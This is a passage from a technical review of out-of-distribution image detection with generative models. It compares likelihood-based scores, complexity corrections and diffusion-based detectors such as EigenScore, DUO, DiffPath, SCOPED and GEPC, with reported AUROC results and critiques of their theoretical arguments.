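A diffusion model's likelihood can come from the ELBO or from the probability flow ODE, a differential equation that carries an image to Gaussian noise along a smooth path with no randomness. The ODE turns the model into a flow with very many small steps, so a continuous version of the change-of-variables rule gives the likelihood. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) used this method in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* and measured an AUROC of 0.064 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, almost the same as the 0.063 of their flow. The ranking stayed inverted when they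 solved the equation more accurately, so the looseness of the ELBO can't be the whole reason that diffusion likelihoods fail.

### Subtracting the compressed length

Heng and colleagues applied the complexity correction of Serrà and colleagues to the ELBO. They found no official code for the correction, so they used another group's implementation. Each row below is one ID set with one score, and each column is an OOD set:

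| ID set and score | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, raw NLL | – | 0.091 | 0.574 | 0.521 | 0.609 |
| CIFAR-10, corrected | – | 0.921 | 0.516 | 0.519 | 0.553 |
| SVHN, raw NLL | 0.990 | – | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.983 |
| SVHN, corrected | 0.080 | – | 0.028 | 0.100 | 0.174 |
| CelebA, raw NLL | 0.814 | 0.105 | – | 0.786 | 0.809 |
| CelebA, corrected | 0.485 | 0.972 | – | 0.510 | 0.559 |

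The correction fixed the two inverted rankings, both with SVHN as the OOD set, but lowered the AUROC on the other ten tasks. The average AUROC over all twelve fell from 0.689 to 0.451, slightly worse than random guessing.

This overshoot isn't peculiar to diffusion models. Osada and colleagues got 0.081 on SVHN vs CIFAR-10 with a corrected flow, against 0.080 here. The fault lies in how much the correction subtracts, which is easier to see if the compressed length $L(x)$ gets an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

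$$S_\lambda(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - \lambda L(x)$$

Serrà and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$. In the earlier invented example, the frog and the house number compress to 4.1 and 2.2 bits per dimension. Subtracting these lengths raises the house number's score by 1.9 relative to the frog's, whichever model produced the NLLs. Under the model trained on CIFAR-10, the house number started only 1.0 below the frog, so the correction put the two in the right order.

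Now suppose a model trained on SVHN assigns an NLL of 1.9 to the house number and 3.6 to the frog. The frog is the novel image this time, and its raw NLL is already higher by 1.7. The correction still raises the house number's score by 1.9 relative to the frog's, so the house number ends up looking more novel by 0.2. Using $\lambda = 1$ amounts to assuming that an image's NLL rises by one bit for every extra bit of compressed length. If it rises by less, the correction subtracts too much from complex images and makes them look familiar.

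Any weight between 0.53 and 0.89 would rank this frog and this house number correctly under both models. Someone with only ID images has no direct way to find that range, and on real images it may not exist. Kamkari and colleagues tried many values of $\lambda$ on flows, testing the CIFAR-10/SVHN and FashionMNIST/MNIST pairs in both directions. Weights that corrected the inverted ranking in one direction worsened detection in the other. Even with the best weight they found, the complexity correction lowered the flow's AUROC on SVHN vs CIFAR-10 from 0.987 to 0.771. The likelihood ratio with a background model lowered it to 0.302. They point out that papers often omit such tasks because the raw likelihood already solves them, which would hide these losses.

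### The Complexity Corrected Likelihood Ratio

A diffusion model can also supply its own background model. Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, observed that faint noise is easier to pick out on a smooth image, even an unfamiliar one, than on a detailed one. The loss at low noise levels should therefore depend mostly on the image's complexity. Their loss curves for a model trained on FashionMNIST fit this account. MNIST digits had a lower loss than the clothing at low noise, but a higher loss as the noise increased.

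They average the loss over all noise levels up to a threshold $k$, which lies below the maximum level $T$:

$$\mathcal{L}^{<k} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=0}^{k} w(t)\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\big\|_1, \qquad w(t) = 0.5 + t/T$$

The double bars with the subscript 1 add up the absolute errors in the predicted noise. The weight $w(t)$ rises from 0.5 at the lowest noise level to 1.5 at the highest, which already reduces the influence of complexity a little. The Complexity Corrected Likelihood Ratio, or CCLR, is

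$$\mathrm{CCLR}_{k/T} = \mathcal{L}^{<k} - \mathcal{L}^{<T}.$$

The first term serves the same purpose as the background model in Ren and colleagues' ratio, but it doesn't require a second network or mutated training data. The second term averages over all levels and is used in place of the full NLL. A low score marks an image as novel.

The formula simplifies. The average over all levels is itself a mixture of the average below $k$ and the average above it, so

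$$\mathrm{CCLR}_{k/T} = \Big(1-\frac{k}{T}\Big)\big(\mathcal{L}^{<k} - \mathcal{L}^{>k}\big).$$

For a fixed threshold, an image counts as novel when its loss at high noise is large compared with its loss at low noise.

Goodier and Campbell tested 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images for each of two dataset pairs. On FashionMNIST vs MNIST, the loss over all noise levels had an AUROC of 0.784. The CCLR had 0.985 with the threshold at half the maximum noise level and 1.000 with each of the four lower thresholds they tried. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the loss over all noise levels had 0.941, and the CCLR had between 0.947 and 0.964, depending on the threshold. They compared the thresholds on the same OOD images they used to calculate these scores. The CCLR's best score, 0.964, is close to the 0.969 they cite for the local autoregressive model and a little above the 0.950 that Serrà and colleagues got with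 Glow.

The starting figure of 0.941 is hard to explain, because other papers measured 0.06 to 0.09 for diffusion likelihoods on this pair and the paper's own loss curves are higher for CIFAR-10 than for SVHN at every noise level, so it is unclear how much the correction contributed to the 0.964.

In both pairs the OOD images are the simpler ones. Kamkari and colleagues adapted the CCLR to their own diffusion models and also tried the opposite direction:

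| Task | Diffusion likelihood | Adapted CCLR |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST vs MNIST | 0.240 | 0.781 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.064 | 0.829 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.360 | 0.553 |
| MNIST vs FashionMNIST | 0.996 | 0.224 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.326 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.996 | 0.357 |

This is the same overshoot as with compressed length. A detailed photograph has a high loss at low noise under a model trained on house numbers, and the CCLR subtracts that loss from the evidence of novelty. The figures may understate the original method's performance, because the adaptation uses a different formulation of diffusion models. Goodier and Campbell report no AUROCs for these directions to check this against.

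### Pairing likelihood with intrinsic dimension

A correction can overshoot because it adds two quantities, and one can cancel the other. Kamkari and colleagues keep the two quantities separate. Alongside the likelihood, they estimate an image's local intrinsic dimension (LID), the number of independent directions in which one can move away from the image and stay where the model's density is high. A point on a circle drawn in a plane has an LID of 1, because one can stay on the circle only by moving along it.

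The reasoning goes back to the puzzle that a model can assign high likelihoods to house numbers and never generate one. Probability is roughly density times volume. If the density around a house number is high and the probability is close to zero, the volume of the high-density region there must be tiny, and a region has little volume when it is thin in most directions. For a region of width $\sigma$ along its long directions and a much smaller width $\varepsilon$ along the others, in three dimensions,

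$$\mathrm{vol}(x) \ \propto\ \varepsilon^3\left(\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\mathrm{LID}(x)}.$$

A model could consist of two Gaussian clusters in three dimensions. The ID cluster has width 1 in two directions and 0.0001 in the third. The OOD cluster has width 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in the other two, and only one sample in a thousand comes from it. The density at its centre is still about ten times the density at the centre of the ID cluster.

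This account also explains why the inversion occurs in only one direction. If the OOD images had a higher intrinsic dimension than the ID images, a high density around them would mean a large probability, and the model would generate such images.

For a flow, the estimate uses the matrix of derivatives of the map from latent values to pixels. The matrix's singular values measure how much the image changes as the latent values move in each direction, and the LID is the number of singular values above a cutoff. For a diffusion model, the researchers make more than 3,072 slightly noisy copies of an image and compute the score function for each, which gives a vector pointing back towards the high-density region, at right angles to it. The number of independent directions among these vectors is the number of directions that leave the region, and subtracting it from 3,072 gives the LID.

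They choose the cutoff without OOD data, by matching the average LID of 80 training images to a standard estimate based on neighbouring training images. With the flow, the cutoff chosen this way gave 0.936 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, while two fixed cutoffs gave 0.730 and 0.737.

The detector flags an image if its likelihood is low or its LID is low. Low likelihood should catch unfamiliar images that are complex, and low LID those that are simple. The flow in these results is a spline flow, which the researchers preferred because their Glow models produced images with visible flaws:

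| Task | Flow, likelihood | Flow, likelihood and LID | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, likelihood and LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST vs MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.562 | 0.528 | 0.560 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
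| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.146 | 0.949 | 0.087 | 0.747 |
| TinyImageNet vs CIFAR-10 | 0.805 | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.908 |

The combined detector never scores lower than the likelihood alone, partly because of how the researchers calculated the AUROC. A detector with two thresholds has no single score to rank images by, so they tried up to 500,000 pairs of thresholds and, for each false-alarm rate, kept the pair that caught the most OOD images. This selection requires knowing which images are OOD, and it lets the calculation ignore the likelihood or the LID, whichever is unhelpful on a given task. On the four tasks where the paper also reports the LID alone, the combined AUROC equals the better of the two individual AUROCs to three decimal places for both models. A deployed detector would need both thresholds in advance and would probably do somewhat worse, since each threshold adds its own false alarms.

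### The typicality test on diffusion likelihoods

The typicality test needs only a likelihood and an average, so it can be applied to a diffusion model unchanged. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) tests it on Glow and a diffusion model with the same datasets, including GTSRB (photographs of traffic signs) and ImageNet32 (everyday photographs at 32 by 32 pixels). For the diffusion model, the paper replaces the full ELBO with one of its terms, the likelihood of the clean image given a copy with the least possible noise. This one-step likelihood takes one network pass instead of a thousand.

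For single images on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the test got 0.860 with Glow and 0.901 with the diffusion model. It also failed on much the same tasks with both:

| Task | Typicality, Glow | Typicality, diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.368 | 0.341 |
| ImageNet32 vs CelebA | 0.286 | 0.284 |
| ImageNet32 vs CIFAR-10 | 0.415 | 0.414 |
| GTSRB vs SVHN | 0.347 | 0.466 |

The one-step likelihood uses only the noise level at which complexity should matter most, so the full ELBO might have done better. Li, Basri and Kluger (2025), in *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-Preserving Maps*, provide a check with a much stronger likelihood model. A cascaded diffusion model generates a small, coarse image first and then adds detail with further diffusion models. Ordinarily this makes the likelihood of the final image intractable, because many different coarse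 versions could have led to it. They avoid the problem by splitting each image into scales with a transform that neither stretches nor squeezes volume, such as a wavelet transform. The log-likelihood of the image is then the sum of the log-likelihoods of its scales:

$$\log p(x) = \log p(z^{(1)}) + \sum_{s=2}^{S}\log p\big(z^{(s)} \mid z^{(1)},\dots,z^{(s-1)}\big)$$

Here $z^{(1)}$ is the coarse image and the later $z^{(s)}$ contain finer and finer detail.

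The wavelet version reached 2.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, a far better likelihood than Glow's 3.35 or PixelCNN++'s 2.92. With the typicality test on single images, it got an AUROC of 0.74 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, and a version with a different transform got 0.71. Both beat the 0.53 that Li and colleagues list for an ordinary diffusion model, but despite the wavelet version's better likelihood, both fell short of the 0.870 that Morningstar and colleagues got with the same kind of test on Glow. Part of the shortfall may come from noisy estimates, since the wavelet paper used only 20 random samples to approximate each likelihood and reports that more samples improve detection.

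### Gradients and the Fisher information metric

Dauncey and colleagues used the typicality test as a baseline for their own method, which measures how much the model's parameters would change if it trained on the new image. A trained model should need only small changes for familiar images and larger ones for unfamiliar images. The size of the change depends on the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the parameters $\theta$.

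Their theoretical argument for using gradients is that an image's likelihood depends on how one encodes the image. Converting 20 CIFAR-10 images from red-green-blue values to hue, saturation and brightness changed their likelihoods by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension. The gap that Nalisnick and colleagues found between CIFAR-10 and SVHN was about 1.1, so the choice of colour format could decide which images look novel. Changing the format adds a term to the log-likelihood that doesn't contain $\theta$, so the gradient with respect to $\theta$ stays the same.

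A plain sum of squared gradients would let a few layers with large values dominate. The Fisher information metric rescales the gradient by its typical size and correlations:

$$\|\nabla_\theta \log p(x)\|_F^2 = \nabla_\theta \log p(x)^{\top} F^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log p(x), \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(y)^{\top}\big]$$

For their Glow, with about 44 million parameters, the matrix $F$ would take up about 7,700 terabytes. They examined small pieces of it and found that the diagonal entries were on average about five times as large as the others, so they treated each layer's part of $F$ as a constant times the identity matrix. They then only had to compute the squared length of each layer's gradient. For each layer, they fit a bell curve to the logarithm of that length on held-out ID images, and they call an image novel if its lengths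 are jointly improbable.

The gradient method worked much better with Glow than with the diffusion model. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN it got 0.875 with Glow and 0.557 with the diffusion model, where the typicality test got 0.901 on the same diffusion model. The diffusion model kept up with Glow only when CelebA was the ID set, scoring 0.964 to Glow's 0.946 on CelebA vs CIFAR-10. On GTSRB vs CIFAR-10 it scored 0.579 to Glow's 0.913. Dauncey and colleagues suggest that Glow benefits from having more layers (1,353 against 276), since each layer contributes a measurement. The one-step likelihood is a less likely explanation, because in tests on batches of five images the gradient method got worse as the noise level increased.

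### Flows and diffusion models with the correction held fixed

Averages over whole sets of tasks give the clearest comparison of the two families. The last row combines two papers, with the FLIF compressor for the flow:

| Score | Tasks | Flow | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood, Kamkari and colleagues | 20 colour tasks | 0.615 | 0.611 |
| Likelihood and LID, Kamkari and colleagues | the same 20 | 0.815 | 0.809 |
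| Typicality test, Dauncey and colleagues | 20 colour tasks | 0.726 | 0.704 |
| Gradient lengths, Dauncey and colleagues | the same 20 | 0.852 | 0.726 |
| Complexity correction, Serrà and colleagues (flow) and Heng and colleagues (diffusion) | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, CelebA and CIFAR-100 | 0.850 | 0.652 |

The diffusion model isn't ahead in any row. The last row is the weakest evidence, because the two groups used different implementations and Serrà's group scored training images as the ID set, which favours the flow. The comparison by Kamkari and colleagues is the best controlled, because one group ran both models on the same tasks and used the full likelihood of each. With the LID added, the diffusion model did better on 11 of the 20 colour tasks and the flow on 8. The diffusion model did better on all four tasks with TinyImageNet as the ID set, and the flow on all four with CelebA. On 12 further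 tasks with grey-scale images, the diffusion model averaged 0.925 and the flow 0.906. The raw likelihoods of the two models differed more on some of these tasks, such as FashionMNIST vs Omniglot (handwritten characters), where the flow's likelihood got 0.085 and the diffusion model's 0.952.

Changing the model family therefore makes little difference when the score is a corrected likelihood. On colour images, diffusion likelihoods invert on the same tasks as flow likelihoods, and subtracting complexity does the same damage in the opposite direction. If diffusion detectors outperform corrected flows, the advantage must come from measuring something other than likelihood.

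## What do diffusion detectors measure instead of likelihood?

For a small colour image, a diffusion model's denoised estimate $D_\theta(x_t,t)$ and its noise prediction $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ each have 3,072 entries, which a likelihood combines into one total. Other detectors use these outputs in other ways. They compare the denoised image with the original, track the predicted noise as the noise level rises, or alter the noisy image slightly and measure how much the network's output changes.

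### Repairing a damaged image

Graham and colleagues introduced DDPM-OOD in 2023. As Heng and colleagues summarise it, the detector adds noise to an image, runs the model's sampling process back to a clean image, and judges the result with a perceptual distance $d$, which tracks how different two images look to a person. In outline, the novelty score is

$$s(x) = \operatorname{mean}_{t}\ d\big(x,\ R_t(x)\big),$$

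where $R_t(x)$ is the reconstruction from noise level $t$. The plain denoising error uses a single guess at each level. Under heavy noise that guess is blurry, because it averages over every plausible original, whereas sampling takes many small steps and ends with one sharp image.

The noise has to hide enough of the image that the model must fill in what is hidden from its training. Otherwise, the model can restore almost any picture. But if the noise hides too much, the model returns a different picture even when the original is familiar. Using several noise levels avoids having to guess the right amount.

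LMD (lift, map, detect), which Liu and colleagues published the same year, masks part of the image and has the diffusion model fill it in. Its score has the same form, but it uses several reconstructions per image and replaces noise levels with masks. A model trained on faces should fill in the missing part of a face convincingly, but fill in the missing part of a house number with something that doesn't fit.

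### Is an unfamiliar image always harder to repair?

Both detectors assume that the model repairs ID images better than OOD images. Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, present this as a mathematical guarantee that holds on average. Write $\mathrm{err}(D_p; q)$ for the mean squared error of the best possible denoiser for distribution $p$ on images from distribution $q$, at one noise level. Their argument rests on the inequality

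$$\mathrm{err}(D_p; q)\ \ge\ \mathrm{err}(D_q; q).$$

With $p$ as the ID distribution and $q$ as the OOD distribution, this means that the ID denoiser does worse on OOD images than a denoiser made for those images would. That is true, but it compares two denoisers on the same images. A detector has one denoiser and needs its error to be higher on OOD images than on ID images, $\mathrm{err}(D_p; q) > \mathrm{err}(D_p; p)$, which doesn't follow from that comparison.

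Suppose, with invented numbers, that a denoiser trained on CIFAR-10 has an error of 10 on CIFAR-10 photographs and 6 on house numbers, and that a denoiser trained on house numbers has an error of 4 on them. The inequality holds because 6 is more than 4, but the CIFAR-10 denoiser still has a lower error on house numbers than on the photographs it was trained on. The paper's illustration doesn't rule this out, because it also compares two models on the same images. It shows that a model trained on CIFAR-100 is more uncertain on faces than a model trained on CelebA.

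Javid and colleagues work out the comparison that a detector needs:

$$\mathrm{err}(D_p;q) - \mathrm{err}(D_p;p) = \big[\mathrm{err}(D_q;q) - \mathrm{err}(D_p;p)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{q}\,\|D_p(x_t) - D_q(x_t)\|^2$$

The bracket is the difference between the errors the two specialists make on their own kinds of image, and it can be positive or negative. The last term, which is never negative, is the extra error from using the wrong specialist. In the invented example, the bracket is 4 − 10 = −6 and the extra error is 2, so the error on house numbers is 4 lower than on photographs.

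Javid and colleagues also trained a denoiser on SVHN to test whether this happens in practice. With CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the ID set, the bracketed term was negative, and the extra error from using the wrong specialist denoiser offset only 18 to 51 percent of it, so SVHN images had the lower reconstruction error. These measurements directly contradict the claimed guarantee, whether or not one accepts the proof.

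They also give a case where the inversion is certain. If the ID and OOD images both follow Gaussian distributions with the same centre, and the OOD images vary less in at least one direction and no more in any other, the best denoiser for ID images always has a lower average error on the OOD images than on the ID images. Nalisnick and colleagues attributed SVHN's high likelihood to this same smaller spread.

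### Two sheets and a midplane

Javid and colleagues use a simple geometric model to show what a detector could measure when reconstruction error fails. The ID points lie on two parallel sheets, and the OOD points lie on the plane halfway between them. Let the sheets be at heights 1 and −1, so that the midplane is at 0, and add noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a noisy point has height $y$, the best ID denoiser predicts an original height of

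$$D(y) = \tanh(y/\sigma^2).$$

This is close to 0 when the point could have come from either sheet, and close to 1 or −1 when the sheet is clear. The posterior variance, which measures how uncertain the model is about the original height after seeing the noisy point, is $1 - \tanh^2(y/\sigma^2)$. Averaging over the noise gives the following values for the vertical direction, the only one in which the two groups differ:

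| Noise $\sigma$ | Squared error, ID | Squared error, OOD | Posterior variance, ID | Posterior variance, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

With light noise, the denoiser usually maps an ID point back to the sheet it came from. It also moves OOD points towards one sheet or the other, so their error is larger than that of ID points, as detection requires. With heavy noise, it predicts a height near 0, roughly the average of the two sheets. That is nearly right for OOD points on the midplane and wrong by almost 1 for ID points on either sheet, so ID points now have the larger error.

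The posterior variance is higher for OOD points in both rows, and Javid and colleagues prove that this holds at every noise level in the model. Noisy OOD points fall near the midplane, where the two sheets are hardest to tell apart, more often than noisy ID points do. The difference is small under heavy noise and approaches zero as the noise increases further.

The table also shows a second gap in the argument for EigenScore, which treats denoising error and posterior variance as the same quantity. The two agree for ID points but not for OOD points, because the model computes its posterior variance as if the input were ID. EigenScore measures this variance, so it can work even where the error is misleading and the argument for the method fails.

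The guarantee doesn't extend far beyond this model. It depends on the OOD points lying between groups of ID points, and nobody has shown that images of house numbers lie between photographs in this sense. If the ID data follow a single Gaussian, the posterior variance is the same for every input, so it can't distinguish OOD inputs from ID ones.

### EigenScore

For images, the posterior variance becomes a covariance matrix, with one row and one column for each of the 3,072 pixel values. It describes how the plausible originals of a noisy image differ from one another. A diffusion model never outputs this matrix, but when noise is simply added to the image, an identity due to Miyasawa links it to the denoiser's derivatives:

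$$\mathrm{Cov}[x \mid x_t] = \sigma_t^2\, \frac{\partial D(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

If a tiny change to the noisy image changes the denoised image a lot, the model assigns substantial probability to different originals. The formula holds in the two-sheet model, where the derivative of $\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$ is $(1-\tanh^2(y/\sigma^2))/\sigma^2$, and multiplying by $\sigma^2$ gives the posterior variance, $1-\tanh^2(y/\sigma^2)$.

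EigenScore adds up the matrix's largest eigenvalues, usually three, which are the variances along the directions of greatest uncertainty. To find those directions without computing the whole matrix, Shoushtari and colleagues start from random directions $v_k$, push the noisy image a small distance $c$ each way along them, and record how the denoised image changes. The changes become the new directions, after a step that keeps them at right angles, and the procedure repeats. Each eigenvalue is then approximately

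$$\lambda_k \approx \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2c}\,\big\|D(x_t + c\,v_k) - D(x_t - c\,v_k)\big\|.$$

The detector averages the eigenvalue sums over repeated noise draws or takes their median, although some settings keep every draw. It then standardises the result at each noise level using the mean and standard deviation from training images, and adds the standardised values across levels to get a score, with a high score indicating a novel image.

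Shoushtari and colleagues justify keeping only the largest eigenvalues with a lemma that all eigenvalues approach $\sigma_t^2$ under heavy noise. The lemma is wrong. If a quantity has variance 1 and the noise has variance 100, the posterior variance is 100/101, or about 0.99, not 100. Javid and colleagues give the correct limit for mixtures of Gaussians, the covariance of the ID data. The advice to avoid heavy noise still holds, because in that limit the model's uncertainty is the same for every input.

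With the same noise levels, EigenScore averaged an AUROC of 0.834 over twelve tasks and plain denoising error averaged 0.652, so the eigenvalues contain information that the error does not. But on CIFAR-100 vs CelebA, EigenScore's AUROC with these settings was 0.448, slightly worse than chance.

### DUO

DUO, Javid and colleagues' detector, also measures how strongly the network responds to small changes, but at an intermediate layer. A later layer can cancel a response before it reaches the denoised image. At one noise level, with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the ID set, sensitivity at the intermediate layers was higher for SVHN than for ID images, while sensitivity at the output was about the same or lower.

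Let $\phi(x_t)$ be the list of activations at the chosen layer. DUO picks 32 random directions $v_j$ and computes

$$r_j = \frac{\phi(x_t + \delta v_j) - \phi(x_t - \delta v_j)}{2\delta}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{j} r_j r_j^{\top},$$

with $\delta = 0.1$. The sensitivity score is the sum of the three largest eigenvalues of $C$, averaged over a few noise levels. EigenScore searches for the directions that matter most, while DUO samples directions at random and gets a cruder estimate with far fewer network passes.

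Sensitivity can differ between ID and OOD inputs even when their activations have the same distribution. Javid and colleagues illustrate this with a single activation that equals $x$ for ID inputs between 0 and 1, and $2(x-2)$ for OOD inputs between 2 and 2.5. Both groups produce activations spread evenly from 0 to 1, so no detector could separate them using the activation value alone. The squared slope is 1 for every ID input and 4 for every OOD input, which separates them perfectly.

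DUO keeps reconstruction error as a second measurement. It standardises both on held-out ID images and combines them as

$$S_\gamma(x) = \gamma\, z_R(x) + (1-\gamma)\, z_J(x),$$

where $z_R$ is the reconstruction score and $z_J$ the sensitivity score. The weight $\gamma$ comes from ID data alone.

Reconstruction error can improve the combined score even when its own ranking is inverted, because it can cancel variation among ID images. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OOD images score 1.5 ID standard deviations higher than ID images on sensitivity and 0.2 lower on reconstruction, and that the two scores have a correlation of −0.5 on ID images. With $\gamma = 0.25$, the difference between the group means shrinks to 1.075, but the standard deviation of the combined score shrinks to 0.66, so the separation rises from 1.5 standard deviations to 1.63. Javid and colleagues saw a similar gain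 on a real task where reconstruction alone was inverted.

### Score lengths and the shape of the path

Mahmood and colleagues had published MSMA, short for multiscale score matching analysis, in 2020, before any of these detectors. It uses the length of the score function at several noise levels:

$$\big(\|s_\theta(x,\sigma_1)\|,\ \dots,\ \|s_\theta(x,\sigma_L)\|\big)$$

Each length measures how steeply the density rises at the input. MSMA treats an image as novel if its list of lengths is unusual for ID images.

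Heng and colleagues extend this idea in DiffPath, which follows an image along the probability flow ODE's path to Gaussian noise by running the DDIM sampler in reverse. The predicted noise $\epsilon_\theta$ gives the path's rate of change. They estimate the path's curvature from the time derivative of this prediction, $\partial_t\epsilon_\theta$, which they compute by subtracting predictions at neighbouring steps. They leave out the full curvature's two other terms because each needs extra derivatives of the network.

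Their theoretical argument is that the KL divergence between two distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ, equals an accumulated squared difference between their score functions. But two vectors can differ and still have the same length, as their own Gaussian example shows. For a Gaussian with mean $a$ and unit variance, the path's rate of change and curvature both have length $\|a\|e^{-t}$. The mean affects this length only through its distance from the origin, so Gaussians centred at $a$ and $-a$ give the same values however far apart they are.

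Images show the same failure. The one-number version of DiffPath, which uses the overall length of $\partial_t\epsilon_\theta$, got an AUROC of 0.500 when the OOD images were CIFAR-10 photographs with the sign of every pixel value reversed. The six-number version keeps the signs. For a vector $v$, let $\langle v\rangle_p = \sum_i v_i^p$. The six statistics are

$$\sum_t \langle\epsilon_\theta\rangle_p \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_t \langle\partial_t\epsilon_\theta\rangle_p \qquad\text{for } p = 1, 2, 3.$$

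The entries of the vector (1, −2, 3) sum to 2, their squares to 14 and their cubes to 20. For the negative of that vector, the sums are −2, 14 and −20. The odd powers can therefore separate vectors that have the same length. The AUROC on the reversed images rose to 0.994.

DiffPath then fits a mixture of Gaussians to the six statistics of the ID training images and flags images where the fitted density is low. This is the same procedure as DoSE, with path statistics in place of Glow's likelihood terms. Only the fitted density depends on the ID data, so the diffusion model works as a general-purpose feature extractor and doesn't have to train on the ID set. Heng and colleagues use one model, trained on either CelebA or ImageNet, for every task. They found that it turned unfamiliar images into approximate Gaussian noise too.

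The method does need some training, since a network with random weights had an average AUROC of 0.501, about chance. It is less clear whether curvature itself separates the datasets. Using 50 steps instead of 10 should make the curvature estimate more accurate, but it lowered the average AUROC from 0.931 to 0.910.

DiffPathV2, which Abdi and colleagues published in 2025, is a successor that Javid and colleagues also class among the methods based on path geometry.

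### SCOPED

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, avoid following a path. They compare two quantities at a single noisy image: the squared length of the score function and the curvature of the log-density. (This is a different curvature from DiffPath's, which describes the path.) Their statistic is

$$T(x) = \frac{\|\nabla \log p(x)\|^2}{-\mathrm{Tr}\,\nabla^2 \log p(x)}.$$

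The trace in the denominator sums the score function's rate of change along each pixel's axis. The numerator and denominator have the same average over samples from $p$, which is a standard result about Fisher information. If both stay close to their averages, as often happens in high dimensions, $T$ should be about 1 for ID images.

For a Gaussian centred at the origin with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions, the score function is $-x/\sigma^2$. Its squared length is $\|x\|^2/\sigma^4$ and the denominator is $d/\sigma^2$, so

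$$T(x) = \frac{\|x\|^2}{d\,\sigma^2}.$$

With $d = 3{,}072$, nearly all samples have values between 0.92 and 1.08. The origin, where the density is highest, has a value of 0. Halving the length of a typical sample gives 0.25, and doubling it gives 4. The statistic therefore detects points that are too close to the centre as well as those too far out.

In this example, however, $T$ and the likelihood both depend only on $\|x\|$, so SCOPED does the same thing as a typicality test. Both miss the repeating sequence that Wang and colleagues constructed, which lies exactly where Gaussian samples concentrate and has $T = 1$. SCOPED can only outperform a typicality test on distributions more complicated than a Gaussian.

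Computing the trace exactly would require thousands of derivatives, so Barkley and colleagues use Hutchinson's estimator, which is based on the identity $\mathrm{Tr}\,J = \mathbb{E}[v^{\top} J v]$ for suitable random vectors $v$. One random vector is often enough, and using it takes about as much computation as another network pass.

The theory fits their robotics data well. They trained one diffusion model on recordings of a simulated humanoid standing and another on recordings of it walking. $T$ stayed close to 1 on the activity a model was trained on, and was higher and more scattered on the other. For images, they use a model trained on CelebA whatever the ID set is, so there is no reason to expect $T$ to be 1 for CIFAR-10 or SVHN. They fit a kernel density estimate to the values of $T$ for ID images at each of two noise levels, one light and one moderate, and use the larger of the two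 novelty scores.

They also multiply $T$ by the sign of the sum of the score function's entries. They say this restores the orientation that squaring removes, but it doesn't follow from the typicality argument. In the Gaussian example, it would randomly change about half of the typical values from 1 to −1. On images, it changes what the detector responds to. At the noise levels they recommend, the sign raised AUROC from 0.602 to 0.924 on CelebA vs CIFAR-10 and lowered it from 0.863 to 0.468 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100.

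### GEPC

Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *GEPC*, test whether the model treats an image and its mirror image consistently. If a distribution contains every image and its mirror image equally often, flipping an image should simply flip its score function. For a transformation $g$, the detector transforms the noisy image, computes the score function, undoes the transformation and measures the discrepancy:

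$$R_t(x_t, g) = \big\|\,g^{-1} s_\theta(g\,x_t,\,t) - s_\theta(x_t,\,t)\,\big\|^2$$

It divides this discrepancy by the squared length of the score function, then averages the result over horizontal and vertical flips, rotations by 90 and 180 degrees, one-pixel shifts and the unchanged image. The idea is that training enforces the symmetry only near the training images, so the discrepancy should be larger elsewhere.

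Rouzoumka and colleagues support this with the example of a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The average squared length of its score function doesn't depend on $\mu$. But if $g$ is equally likely to change nothing or reverse every sign, the average discrepancy is $2\|\mu\|^2/\sigma^4$, so it reveals a shift in the mean that the score length doesn't.

This example gives each Gaussian its own score function, but a detector applies one fixed model to every input. For a fixed Gaussian model, the discrepancy is the same at every $x$, so it can't separate any two images. The paper's more general argument for a model trained on a different dataset also fails. It guarantees that the discrepancy grows with distance from the training images only when the slowest rate at which the score function changes with distance exceeds the fastest, which is impossible. A network that was perfectly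 symmetric everywhere would also have a discrepancy of zero on every image, however unfamiliar.

GEPC's choice of transformations is also debatable, because photographs of animals and faces have a right way up, so vertical flips and 90-degree rotations change their distribution. DUO makes the opposite assumption. It uses rotated and flipped copies of ID images as stand-ins for novel images, and chooses the layer that best separates the copies from the originals. GEPC's assumption suits radar images of open sea better, because they have no right way up. When Rouzoumka and colleagues applied GEPC to such images, the discrepancy was low over empty water and concentrated on ships and their wakes.

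### Fitted densities and fixed directions

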